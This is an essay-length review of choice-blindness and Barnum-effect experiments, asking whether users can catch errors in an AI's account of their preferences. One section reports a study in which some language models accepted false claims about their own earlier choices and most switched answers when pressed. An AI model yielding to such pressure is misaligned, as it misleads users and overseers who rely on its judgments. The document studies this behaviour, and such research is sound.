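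Moral opinions are closer to what an AI's account of a user's preferences contains. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Roughly half rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news. One statement was that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

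The researchers had glued a slip with the original statements over part of the first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed reversed statements underneath. Her rating was still in place, but it now meant that she wanted the monitoring permitted. She read three statements aloud, two of them reversed. After each one, the experimenter summed up her position ("so you do agree that ...") and the participant explained it.

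Participants corrected 33.8 percent of the reversed principles and 48.6 percent of the reversed issues at the time, and 69 percent of participants accepted at least one reversal. Raters who read transcripts without knowing the original answers judged that 53 percent of participants had argued unequivocally against their own earlier position at least once.

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues used a similar trick near the end of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Participants rated 12 policies that divided the left and right coalitions, such as raising petrol taxes. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet with answers that favoured the other side and stuck it over the original. This changed about seven answers per person, and the experimenter asked them to explain about four of these. Participants corrected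 22 percent of the altered answers they were asked to explain.

The next step resembles checking an AI's account more closely than anything else in these experiments. The experimenter and the participant added up the answers to get an overall left-right score, which is a general claim about the person drawn from individual responses. For 92 percent of participants, this score contradicted their stated voting intention or, if they were undecided, their real answers. All of these participants acknowledged the score as their own. The experimenter had failed to produce a contradictory score for the other 8 percent, so none of them had rejected one.

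As Hall and colleagues point out, it was logical for participants to accept the score after accepting the answers, because anyone could check the addition. The participants' mistake was accepting the answers. An AI account that displays its evidence carries a similar risk. A user who sees three real quotations from her chats and a conclusion that follows from them may agree without asking whether the quotations are typical of her.

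Participants could also accept the score without fully accepting it as a description of their politics. About half of those whose voting intention didn't change said they had ignored the score because of their ideology or how they had voted before. Other participants' voting intentions moved towards the false score, which is a separate effect from failing to correct it.

### Counting detections

The detection rate in a choice blindness experiment depends partly on what the researchers count as detection. Participants may object at the time, for example by saying "that's not the one I picked" (concurrent detection), or say after the experiment that they had noticed something (retrospective detection). The supermarket study also counted shoppers who said that the jam or tea seemed stronger or sweeter the second time, even if they never suspected a switch.

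Retrospective detection is harder to interpret because it depends on how much the interviewer reveals. In the 2005 face study, interviewers began with open questions, eventually revealed the trick, and then asked anyone who claimed to have noticed it to pick out the switched pictures. Johansson and colleagues counted correct picks even when the person had also picked unswitched pictures. This generous method brought total detection to 26 percent. If the interviews had stopped after the first question about anything odd, they would have found only one retrospective detection.

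Detection rates also depend on whether switches or people are counted. In the election study, participants corrected 22 percent of the altered answers they explained, but 53 percent of participants corrected at least one. Catching one switch also makes people suspicious of the next, so the 2005 study also reports lower detection rates that exclude the trials after a person's first detection.

Other experiments have found quite different rates. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic 20 women's faces looked, on a scale from 1 to 10. A computer then showed them each face with their rating, but it had changed three of the ratings by three points. Participants noticed 107 of these 264 changes, or 40.5 percent. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the share they missed.) The researchers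 did not count changes that participants reported noticing only afterward, because the final questionnaire had confused many participants.

The detection rate can also change when the same people do the same task with different pictures. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 participants caught 34.4 percent of switches between neutral faces and 17.8 percent of switches between sad faces, including switches they reported later.

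| What the researchers switched or altered | Participants | Reported at the time | Reported then or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen face | 120 | 13% | 26% |
| Chosen jam | 180, shared with tea | 14.4% | 33.3% |
| Chosen tea | 180, shared with jam | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| Moral principles | 81 | 33.8% | 42–44% |
| Current moral issues | 79 | 48.6% | 50% |
| Answers to an election survey | 113 | 22% | – |
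| Ratings of faces | 88 | 40.5% | – |

The jam and tea totals include shoppers who said only that the taste or smell had changed. The figure for moral principles is a range because the paper's text and table give different numbers for later reports.

These rates limit how much an observer can learn from a participant's silence. If nobody ever objects to a true record, the likelihood ratio for silence is 1 divided by the share of false records that pass without objection. The ratio is 1 / 0.87, or about 1.15, for faces and 1 / 0.514, or about 1.9, for current moral issues. If an observer starts out 50 percent sure that a record is true, the participant's silence raises that to 53 percent for faces and 66 percent for moral issues.

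The calculation holds regardless of why participants didn't object. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* that some may have noticed the switch and kept quiet. That would greatly change what the experiments can show about self-knowledge, but a developer who sees only that nobody objected can't tell people who noticed from people who didn't.

### Missing a change without forgetting the answer

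Sagana and colleagues tested whether choice blindness occurs because people forget what they chose. They told participants that some of their ratings of faces had been changed, without saying which, and asked for the originals. Participants gave their exact original rating for 46.2 percent of the faces with changed ratings and 45.8 percent of the others. For the changed ratings, they came within one point of the original 84.5 percent of the time. They did not do significantly better on the changes they had noticed than on the ones they had missed.

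The researchers acknowledge that participants may have judged the faces again instead of remembering their ratings. In either case, many people who had accepted a wrong number could still give roughly the right one when asked. This is a reason to ask users what they prefer before showing them an AI's account of their preferences.

### Choosing between AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the procedure to a task that AI companies use to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses from a model and pick the better one. Their choices train a second model, the reward model, which scores new responses. Wu tested whether people doing this task would notice if someone reversed their choices.

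Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. They read the preceding conversation, saw both responses side by side and selected one. After half of the choices, a new page showed one response under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a written reason. On four of these ten pages, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 switches, so 91 percent went unreported. Thirty-nine of the 50 people missed all four of their switches. One participant, choosing between two answers about why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked the one that explained the link with Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

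That example is less typical than it may seem. Language models sorted the 200 written reasons by which response they matched, and the classifications then had a manual check. Apart from the 18 objections, there were three kinds:

- **Accepted (21 percent).** The reason fitted only the response on the page, as in the Lucifer example.
- **Recall (34.5 percent).** The reason fitted the response the person had originally chosen.
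- **Generic (35.5 percent).** The reason could have fitted either one, such as "Good response. I like it".

Only the first group clearly gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Wu interprets the second group's responses as a sign of implicit detection, in which people retain their original choice without consciously noticing the switch. But they may have written their reasons from memory and barely looked at the page. They would then have missed the switch because they hadn't read the text, even if their preferences were clear to them. Users who skim a profile before approving it may miss errors for the same reason.

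Twenty participants (40 percent) showed some awareness of the switches. Eleven had objected at least once, and the other nine had apparently never objected but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Even those who described it had missed most of their own switches. The detection rate is therefore 9 percent of switches, 22 percent of participants, or 40 percent of participants if later awareness counts.

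The small sample does not seriously threaten the main result. Wu gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 86.2 to 94.2 percent for the share of switches that went unreported. This calculation treats the 200 trials as independent, even though each person contributed four. Allowing for this would widen the margin of error from about 4 percentage points to 5 or 6.

The task itself is a bigger limitation. Participants had no personal stake in the responses, which they had never seen before, and many of the pairs may have been close calls. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1 percent of the time, when guessing would give about 50. Someone who barely preferred one answer has little reason to object when shown the other. The page also showed only one response, whereas professional annotation tools often show both. Participants also had to write a reason, which may have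 made them read more carefully or just pushed them to come up with one.

The results also don't show that people's original choices were wrong. In ordinary annotation, nobody reverses a person's choice after they make it. The experiment tests how well people check a record of what they chose, so it is more relevant to users' approval of AI accounts than to the quality of training labels.

Wu also tested how undetected wrong labels affect reward models by deliberately reversing some of the training labels. With 10 percent of labels reversed, the smaller of two models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy on new pairs. A developer watching that figure would probably not notice the errors, so if people approve false records, later performance tests may not reveal the problem either.

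### Could a language model check instead?

If people are poor at catching false records, a developer might use a language model to catch them instead. Wu tested fifteen models from eight providers, all well behind the best models of late 2026. Each model chose between two responses and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly told it that it had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5 percent of trials, while the other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 percent.

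The models had an advantage because their first answer was still in the conversation. When that answer contained only a choice, with no reasons, four models became much easier to mislead. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, went from accepting 1.5 percent of the false statements to accepting 51.7 percent. The median model also switched 91.4 percent of the time when the experimenter described its choice correctly but said the other response was much better and asked it to reconsider. This is a different failure from missing a false record, since a model may change its answer even when it can still correctly identify its first choice.

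These results support using a model to check an account against a log. For example, the model could catch a memory entry saying that a user asked for vegetarian recipes when she had asked for steak. But the models Wu tested were checking statements about their own choices, and they had the evidence available. A model standing in for the user would have to judge whether she really prefers vegetarian food, and the log may not contain the answer. If the model also defers to confident claims, it might approve an account just because the system that wrote it sounded confident.

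### What carries over to accounts of preferences

When a participant pointed at one face and the experimenter handed her the other, she could have caught the switch by remembering a single choice from a few seconds or minutes earlier. An AI's account of a user's preferences is usually a more general claim, such as that she values privacy over recognition. The user can compare this claim with years of experience, which may make her better at judging it than the participants were at catching a switch. But no single memory would prove the claim false, so it may also be easier for her to think of some way it is true.

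The participants also had unusually good reasons to trust what they saw, because it was their own questionnaire or a picture they had just watched someone slide towards them. In the election study, people who corrected an answer said they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale, and only one participant suspected that the experimenter had tampered with the answer. A user who reads an AI's account knows that a machine has made guesses about her, so she may be more willing to disagree.

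The user may also have a button for saying whether the AI's account is right, whereas the experimenters never asked participants to look for mistakes. Johansson and colleagues had "no doubt" that most people would have spotted the switched faces immediately if that had been the task. The experiments therefore resemble a user leaving a memory entry uncorrected more closely than a user stopping to check a claim.

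Strong opinions probably help people notice that their answers have been reversed, but only somewhat. In the study of moral opinions, people were more likely to correct a reversal the more strongly they had agreed or disagreed with the statement, but they still missed 31.4 percent of the reversals of their most extreme ratings. Reversing an extreme rating also changed it the most, from 1 to 9 for example, so it is unclear whether people noticed because of the strength of their opinion or the size of the change. People who described their moral convictions as strong in general were no better than others at catching reversals. In the election study, neither political engagement nor certainty predicted who would make corrections.

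There is also some evidence that familiarity helps people catch reversals. Politically active participants caught more of them when the statements were about current issues than when they were about general principles. Once the researchers took this into account, they found no remaining difference between issues and principles. So the experiments give only weak evidence that abstract wording makes false statements harder to catch. The statements were also all fairly specific, and each reversal meant the opposite of the original. A reader would find much less to object to in an account such as "You care about doing the right thing."

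People can also approve a distorted description of themselves when no one has tricked them. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers chose between their own paragraph and an AI's version of it, which they could edit. Among writers who received no warning, 57.8 percent strictly preferred the AI's version. Warning writers that AI might distort their writing in ways they would object to did not reliably change this figure or make them edit more. They may have accepted some distortion in return for clearer prose, or the warning may not have helped them find the distortions. A user could approve an AI's account of her preferences for either reason.

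People who miss switched faces might still be able to check a summary of their preferences. The rates come from different tasks, and a user who reads a specific claim carefully might do much better than any of these participants. But developers can't assume that she would, because in most of these experiments participants didn't object to the majority of false records.

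## Do people miss the switch, or notice it and say nothing?

People who let a false record pass in a choice blindness experiment may have noticed that it was wrong and said nothing, which is known as covert detection. Grassi and colleagues argue that this is common enough to cast doubt on choice blindness as a general phenomenon. Moore and Haggard raised the possibility in 2006, and two of the Lund University researchers who devised the method responded in *Reply to commentary by Moore and Haggard* (2006). Grassi and colleagues added measurements of what people had noticed but not reported.

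### Eight switches and an eye tracker

In their first experiment, 41 people viewed pairs of colour photographs on a computer and tried to pick the one in each pair that had scored higher in a photography contest. After 16 of the 30 choices, the screen showed a single photograph for five seconds, then a prompt to explain aloud why they had chosen it. Eight times it was the photograph they had turned down, and nobody had told them this might happen.

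An eye tracker recorded participants' pupil size during those five seconds, because pupils widen when people are surprised. At the end, an experimenter asked whether they had noticed anything special, and only then revealed the switches. Participants filled in a questionnaire about what they had noticed and why they hadn't mentioned it. They also looked at a sheet of all 30 pairs in a new order and marked the ones they thought the program had switched.

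Participants objected aloud to 56 percent of the switches but picked out 84 percent of them on the sheet. On average, they marked less than one pair each by mistake. Ten people never objected, yet they later identified an average of 6.7 of their eight switches, about as many as everyone else.

The second experiment used monochrome photographs of women's faces, like those in the original choice blindness study. Its 23 participants reported a similar share of switches at the time (60 percent). Afterwards, they picked out only 43 percent and wrongly marked about two unswitched pairs each.

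Grassi and colleagues count an unreported switch as covertly detected if the participant identified it on the sheet. By this measure, people had noticed 135 of 206 unreported switches, or 65.5 percent. The rate differed widely between the experiments, at 115 of 138 for the photographs and 20 of 68 for the faces.

In the first experiment, people gave mundane reasons for keeping quiet. Of 13 participants who reported some switches but not others, 11 thought they had pressed the wrong key and 7 suspected a fault in the experiment (they could give several reasons). Nine of the ten who never objected assumed that the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant was surprised by the first two switches ("Huh? I did not choose that") but then gave reasons for choosing the picture anyway.

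Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. If they knew it was the wrong picture, they weren't confabulating, because people who confabulate believe their own explanations. But a researcher with only a transcript of those explanations couldn't have told whether they were confabulating.

### Noticing at the time or working it out later

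The obvious weakness of the memory test, which Grassi and colleagues acknowledge, is that participants took it after learning about the switches. Someone may remember choosing a lighthouse and talking about a harbour without having noticed the mismatch. Once she hears that the program switched some pictures, she can work out that this was one of them. The sheet would then show what she remembered, which may be more than she noticed during the task.

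Hindsight can't fully explain the results for the photographs. When the experimenter asked about anything special, 30 of the 41 participants mentioned the changes before being told about them. Some of these participants had never objected, including one who said that a wrong picture had appeared "from time to time". These answers show that people had noticed some switches, but not how many.

The evidence from the faces is weaker, and the memory test could overestimate or underestimate how many switches people noticed silently. Participants later identified only 53 percent of the switches they had complained about aloud, so the test probably also missed some that they had noticed silently. If they remembered both kinds equally well, and marked unnoticed switches as often as they wrongly marked unswitched pairs (about 9 percent of the time), then they noticed about 47 percent of the unreported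 switches, well above the 29 percent they identified. The true figure is lower if hindsight helped them identify switches they had missed at the time.

The face experiment also shows that people can notice a switch and not mention it when asked an open question. All but one of the 23 participants had objected to at least one switch while choosing, yet only 11 of 20 mentioned the switches when asked if they had noticed anything special. A user may similarly answer "no" to "Did anything look wrong?" even though she saw a mistake in her profile.

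### Surprise or effort?

In both experiments, participants' pupils widened more for switched pictures than for unswitched ones, even when they said nothing. Grassi and colleagues interpret this as surprise, and therefore as a sign that people had noticed. A simple rule based on pupil size correctly classified trials as switched or unswitched 61 to 66 percent of the time, but it didn't predict whether the participant had objected.

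An earlier eye-tracking study led to the opposite conclusion. Pärnamets (2015), in *Observing and influencing preferences in real time*, describes 76 people choosing between faces in 36 rounds, eight of which included a switch. They caught 59 percent of the switches, and their pupils were wider when they caught one than when they didn't. Pärnamets concluded that this helps rule out the explanation that participants were just going along with what the experimenter seemed to want.

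Published descriptions of that study disagree about the more important comparison, between unreported switches and ordinary trials. According to Grassi and colleagues, pupils were also wider for unreported switches than for ordinary trials, which the original researchers attributed to mental effort without awareness. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, another Lund thesis, describes very little difference. Grassi and colleagues reply that the study had no memory test, so its unreported switches probably included both real misses and silent detections. Such a mixture would also produce an average pupil size between those for reported switches and ordinary trials.

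Their own pupil data don't settle the question either. The photograph experiment produced only 16 usable recordings, from 11 people, of switches that participants neither reported nor identified later. That is too few to show whether pupils stay small when someone really misses a switch. In the face experiment, pupils widened for such switches. Participants may have noticed these switches and then forgotten them, or pupils may react to a mismatch without the person ever becoming aware of it.

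Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2018), in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, found similarly ambiguous evidence. They had 119 people watch films of minor crimes and try to pick each culprit out of a set of photographs. Two days later, participants explained their decisions as if to a judge, but for two of the four culprits the researchers misstated their decision. Participants objected to only 19 percent of these switches at the time. Yet their average confidence fell from 69 to 44 percent for the switched decisions, and only from 71 to 66 percent for the unswitched ones.

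The objectors can't account for all of that drop. Even if their confidence had fallen to zero and everyone else's had fallen by the usual five points, the average would have dropped by about 17 points instead of 25. Many people who said nothing must therefore have felt less sure. They may have suspected a switch without saying so, or they may just have thought that the face in front of them didn't look much like the culprit.

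### Telling people to look for switches

Vogel argued against the idea that people notice the switch and say nothing in a thesis that appeared more than a year before the paper by Grassi and colleagues. Vogel cited several studies in which people who were more compliant, or more anxious to make a good impression, were no more likely to let switches pass. These studies are weak evidence against the reasons Grassi's participants gave, because someone who thinks she pressed the wrong key can stay quiet without any special wish to please.

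A better test is to ask people to look for switches, which removes most reasons for keeping quiet. *Choice blindness persists despite explicit instructions to detect false feedbacks* (Vogel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment. Vogel's thesis gives results for 200 people who chose between faces online. Half knew that the program would sometimes show the wrong face and had instructions to catch it. They still missed 24 percent of the switches, while the other half missed 58 percent.

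Most of that 24 percent were probably real misses. Some participants may have changed their minds. The button for objecting said "I actually preferred the other face", so a person who now liked the new face had no reason to press it. The 34-point difference between the groups is harder to interpret. The instructions made objecting acceptable but also made people look more carefully, so people may have noticed more switches, reported more of the ones they noticed, or both.

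### What makes people object

People object more readily when they expect mistakes. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025), Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues interrupted a face-choosing task with a fake Windows error. An actor posing as a researcher then either fixed it confidently or admitted he didn't really know how. At the next switch, 44 percent of participants who had met the incompetent researcher objected, compared with 11 percent of those who had met the competent one. By the last switch, four rounds later, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

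They found the same pattern when the actor, posing as another participant, praised or criticized the laboratory in the waiting room. None of those who had heard praise objected to the first switch, while 25 percent of the others did. Among 442 people online, a welcome message suggesting that the researchers were inexperienced had a smaller effect. Both effects had faded by the second switch.

Marchant and colleagues explain these results by proposing that a switch gives people a vague sense that something is wrong, and that they object only if this sense passes a threshold. The threshold is lower when they think errors are likely or when objecting is easy. Vogel and colleagues similarly suggest that trust in what the screen displays can override signs of a mismatch. If these explanations are right, there may be no sharp line between missing a switch and noticing it but saying nothing, because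 many people will have had a faint doubt and dismissed it.

Grassi's participants also objected more often as the switches went on. Only 10 of the 41 objected to the first switched photograph, although 31 identified it afterwards. A longer run of correct faces before the first switch made Vogel's uninstructed participants less likely to catch it. A user may therefore be more likely to overlook a wrong line in an otherwise accurate profile than in one full of mistakes.

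Having a second person present may help a little. In another experiment that Pärnamets describes, pairs who chose together caught 35 percent of switches, while individuals caught 20 percent. That is about what one would expect if each member of a pair were as likely to object as someone working alone.

The type of choice has less consistent effects. In Grassi's face experiment, people reported fewer switches between similarly attractive faces, but similarity made no difference in the photograph experiment. In both experiments, people who felt more confident about a choice were more likely to object when the program switched it. Confidence had little relation to which switches they identified later, which suggests that unsure people often noticed a switch and said nothing. In the eyewitness study, confidence didn't predict detection.

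People also seem to catch more switches when their preferences are strong or familiar. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate caught about 85 percent of the switches. But giving people a reason to care has done little to raise detection. Grassi and colleagues told about half of the participants in the photograph experiment that each correct answer would improve their chances of winning a 50-euro voucher, and these participants reported no more switches than the rest. This was a weak test, because both groups were already highly motivated and the prize rewarded good guesses about the contest, not correcting a switch.

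Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014), in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, told some pupils aged 11 to 16 that their headmaster would use their choices to decide on new classroom chairs and other changes. Other pupils chose between the same objects but were told nothing about their school. The two groups were about equally likely to object to a switched chair (11 and 10 percent) and to report the switch afterwards (58 and 55 percent). Each pupil saw only one switch, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Results for children aged 7 to 10 were inconsistent. In a task with erasers, the younger children caught more switches when asked which one they liked than when asked a factual question, such as which animal was faster, but the older children caught fewer.

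### General warnings

Sagana and colleagues tested whether a warning would help eyewitnesses. Before explaining their decisions, one group read that "procedural errors can occur" in identification procedures. Two other groups received a warning only after explaining all their decisions, and a fourth received none.

The paper's reported odds imply that the first group objected to about 31 percent of the switches at the time, compared with about 19 percent for the group with no warning and 14 percent for each of the other two. The paper concludes that an early warning leads people to object sooner, but the evidence is modest. None of the other three groups had seen a warning at that point, yet the first group differed significantly from only two of them.

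By the end of the final questionnaire, participants had detected 61 percent of the switches, and the warnings had not raised this total. Most detections came after the questionnaire told everyone that some people in the study had seen switched faces. Sagana and colleagues suggest that this notice was stronger than any of their warnings because it was more specific. Vogel's instructions were also specific, and participants missed far fewer switches. A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" is closer to the general warning, so it probably won't do much to help users find errors in their profiles.

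### How much silence proves

An error that nobody reports stays in place whether or not anyone noticed it, as Wu points out about training data. But encouraging people to object could help a developer more if those people noticed the error than if they missed it.

The table shows estimates of this gain, assuming that half of all records are accurate and that nobody objects to an accurate one. For the experiments by Grassi and colleagues, it compares what happened with what would have happened if participants had reported every switch they later identified.

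| Situation | False records that pass in silence | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability that an unchallenged record is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, actual reports | 44% | 2.3 | 70% |
| Photographs, if people had reported every switch they later identified | 7% | 14 | 93% |
| Monochrome faces, actual reports | 40% | 2.5 | 71% |
| Monochrome faces, if people had reported every switch they later identified | 26% | 3.8 | 79% |
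| Vogel's faces, no instructions | 58% | 1.7 | 63% |
| Vogel's faces, told to look for switches | 24% | 4.2 | 81% |

If most users who let errors pass are disagreeing silently, the remedy is to make objections easy and expected. Grassi and colleagues recommend that experiments make reporting a mismatch no harder than staying quiet. For a profile, that could mean putting "right" and "wrong" buttons of equal size beside each line and telling users that their task is to find the mistakes. Telling them that an error is probably the system's fault would also help, since many of Grassi's participants blamed themselves for pressing the wrong key. The effects in Marchant's experiments faded within a few rounds, so users may need reminding.

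Encouraging objections also leads people to reject accurate records slightly more often. In Marchant's online experiment, participants wrongly objected to 3.9 percent of unswitched faces when the researchers seemed inexperienced and 2.4 percent when they seemed competent.

If users don't notice the errors, a better button won't help. Developers then need tests that work whether or not users spot a mistake, such as asking users what they prefer before they see the account, or checking whether the account predicts their later choices. Vogel's results suggest that such tests would be useful even if people often notice errors without saying so, since people who were looking for switches still missed about a quarter of them.

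## Why do people accept descriptions that were not written about them?

Accepting a description that was not written about you can be correct, unlike overlooking a switched photograph, because the description may be true of almost everyone. In the classic demonstration, *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949), Forer had 39 students in an introductory psychology class fill in a questionnaire about topics such as hobbies, reading and secret hopes. A week later, each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches were identical, and Forer had taken most of the 13 statements from a newsstand astrology book.

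The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. The average was about 4.3, and only five students gave it less than 4. Forer then read the first statement aloud and asked who had found something similar in their own sketch. Every hand went up, and the students started laughing.

One of the statements was "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which 38 of the 39 students marked as true. It leaves out how often and how harshly, so anyone who has ever regretted a remark can agree with it. Another, which 37 students accepted, was that the reader prefers "a certain amount of change and variety". That could describe someone who moves to a new country every two years or someone who varies their lunch once a week.

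Forer's explanation was that people differ in how much of a trait they have, but seldom in whether they have it. A statement that omits the amount can be true of someone without distinguishing them from anyone else. Psychologists later named the tendency to accept such statements after P. T. Barnum, a circus owner who tried to offer something for everyone.

### The statements Forer's students doubted

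Forer also asked the students to mark each statement as true, false or uncertain. They marked some statements true much less often than others, which the average of 4.3 doesn't show.

| Statement, shortened | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are critical of yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
| You like some change and variety | 37 | 1 | 1 |
| You are sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved | 34 | 1 | 4 |
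| You have a lot of unused capacity | 23 | 1 | 15 |
| You have had problems with sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your aspirations are unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

Students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements on average. Some gave the sketch a perfect score after accepting only eight. Forer concluded that overall ratings of a sketch are more misleading than ratings of its individual statements.

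The students' approval also extended to the questionnaire that had supposedly produced the sketch. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5, and these ratings had no significant relationship to how many statements a student had accepted. The harshest critic accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4. If a developer asks users to rate a profiling feature, their ratings may depend just as little on whether the profiles are right.

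Three weeks after revealing the trick, Forer asked the students to write down their ratings from memory. Of the 32 who were present, eight remembered giving the sketch a lower rating than they had, and none remembered giving it a higher one. People who have learned that an account was false may therefore understate how much they believed it.

*Getting Students Interested in Psychological Measurement by Experiencing the Barnum Effect* (2024) reports a much larger replication. Five cohorts of psychology students, 2,269 people, took a fake test online before their first course on psychological measurement. Eighty-five percent rated the test's effectiveness above the neutral point, and 77 percent were willing to use it as future psychologists. Because the students were judging the test rather than the accuracy of a sketch, these figures are comparable to the ratings of Forer's questionnaire.

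Adults outside the classroom can be less impressed by such profiles. Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová (2020), in *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity*, showed the same vague profile to 473 adults online, telling some that it came from their date of birth and others from psychological tests. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the accuracy of the profile and the method at 4.18 on average, barely above the midpoint. People who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer tended to give lower ratings, though the correlation was modest (−0.25).

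### Why people say yes

People accept these descriptions in large part because the statements have high base rates, meaning they are true of most people. Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the research of the previous decades and objected to the idea that participants were simply gullible. They argued that people accept many of these statements because they are accurate, and that hardly anyone would accept a clearly false one, such as that they have one brown eye and one grey.

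A statement can also have a high base rate within a group. "You find that study is not always easy" is a safe thing to tell a student. A language model given a user's age and job can make similarly safe guesses.

Two-sided wording makes a statement hard to reject. Of Forer's students, 34 agreed that they were sometimes outgoing and sometimes reserved, and one disagreed. Whichever way a reader remembers behaving, half of the statement fits. Dickson and Kelly mention several researchers who think that vague wording lets readers supply their own meaning. There is little evidence that wording is a separate cause of acceptance, because two-sided statements also tend to be true of most people.

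The evidence for flattery is stronger. In 1955 the psychologist Norman Sundberg had two judges review the personality descriptions from his study. The most widely accepted descriptions had five favourable statements for every unfavourable one, while the least accepted had two for every one. Later researchers varied the tone deliberately, and nearly all of them found that people accepted favourable descriptions more readily. The one exception measured acceptance by having judges interpret participants' comments. When other researchers repeated that experiment and asked for ratings instead, participants rated the favourable version higher.

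Some of this preference may be a preference for accuracy. "You often let your friends down" is less pleasant than "You care about your friends", but it is true of fewer people. *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers' self-efficacy* largely avoids this problem because it gave trainee mathematics teachers feedback on how well they had performed. Participants were more accepting of overly positive feedback than of overly negative feedback, although the effect was small.

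People also accept a description more readily when they believe it was written for them. In 1972 Snyder and Larson gave people a general personality description, telling some that it was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate. Several later experiments found the same, and two found no significant difference. Because the groups differed only in what they were told about the text's origin, base rates and wording cannot explain the higher ratings, which are some of the clearest evidence of suggestibility in this research.

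People keep some sense of how general such a text is. In 1977 Greene asked students whether a description captured them as unique individuals. They said it didn't and that it would suit their classmates equally well, even though they rated it as accurate. In a later study by Harris and Greene, students rated a Barnum profile as more accurate than their real results from a personality test, but less specific to them. So asking people "Would this also fit most people you know?" can reveal a doubt they don't mention when asked "Is this accurate?"

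People seem to accept a description almost as readily from a novice as from an expert. Snyder and Larson's participants gave descriptions an average rating of 4.6 whether they came from a graduate student or a clinical psychologist. In another pair of experiments, the average was 4.38 when a psychologist delivered the description and 4.05 when an admittedly inexperienced student gave it to a friend. Ratings this high left little room for a more impressive source to raise them. However, people accepted unfavourable descriptions more readily from someone of high status.

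Early experiments with computers had similar results, with participants rating computer printouts and handwritten profiles about equally. One group of researchers had expected the computer's prestige to make people more accepting of unfavorable feedback, but found no sign of this effect. The experiments date from 1972 and 1984, so they are weak evidence about how people react to a chatbot that has talked with them for months.

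Acquiescence adds to all of these. According to the University of Arkansas' *Personality Tests May Make People Look Better Than They Are*, the psychologists Knowles and Condon found that only 15 percent of people answer personality questions consistently. The other 85 percent contradict themselves depending on the phrasing, for example by saying yes to an assertion and no to a negation that indicates the same trait. Confusion may explain part of this, since a question like "Are you not an introvert?" is easy to misread.

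Forer's experiment can't show how much acquiescence contributed, because he included no reversed versions of his statements. But acquiescence can't have been the only cause, because a student who agreed with everything would also have accepted the statement about unrealistic aspirations, and only 12 did.

### Real profiles against fake ones

Sundberg also compared a fake description with participants' genuine results from the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire. Dickson and Kelly report that women tended to prefer the fake, while men showed no such tendency. This is less damning than it sounds, because a genuine result contains specific claims, some of which will be wrong, while a fake made of Barnum statements can be true of nearly everybody.

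A fairer comparison is between a genuine profile and a false one that is equally specific. Poškus, Kairys and colleagues (2014) made this comparison in *„Jūsų NEO išvada“* ("Your NEO Summary"), using a questionnaire that measures five broad traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. A week after filling it in, 175 Lithuanian students received a one-page summary. Of these, 55 received their genuine summary and 120 received a reversed one, so that a talkative, sociable student would read that she was reserved.

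On a scale from 1 to 6, students rated the genuine summaries 5.04 on average and the reversed ones 4.31. They evidently noticed some inaccuracy in the reversed summaries, but the median rating for these was 4, so at least half of the students who got one placed it on the accurate side of the scale. If a developer counted every rating of 4 or more as an endorsement, an endorsement would be at most twice as likely for a genuine summary as for a reversed one (a likelihood ratio of at most 2).

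Some of the reversed summaries were only mildly wrong. For example, students with almost exactly average extraversion were told that they were very high or very low in it, which was more an exaggeration than a reversal. Poškus and colleagues thought that the mildness of such errors and the Barnum effect had both raised the ratings.

People are better at recognizing their own profile when they can compare it with another. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students saw a real summary of their results from the same kind of questionnaire alongside a bogus one, and picked out the real one more often than chance would predict. They couldn't do this with summaries from their astrological birth charts, presumably because the real chart described them no better than the bogus one. Yet their accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both the questionnaire and the astrological summaries. Someone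 who saw only the ratings would have missed that the students knew enough about themselves to do better than chance with the questionnaire summaries.

People's ability to tell their own profile from a false one can be weak enough for a small study to miss. Greene, Harris and Macon (1979) gave students their actual personality profile and its opposite. Senior and graduate students reliably picked the right one, but second-year students did so only in a second test. They recognised their intellectual strengths and weaknesses more reliably than their personal traits.

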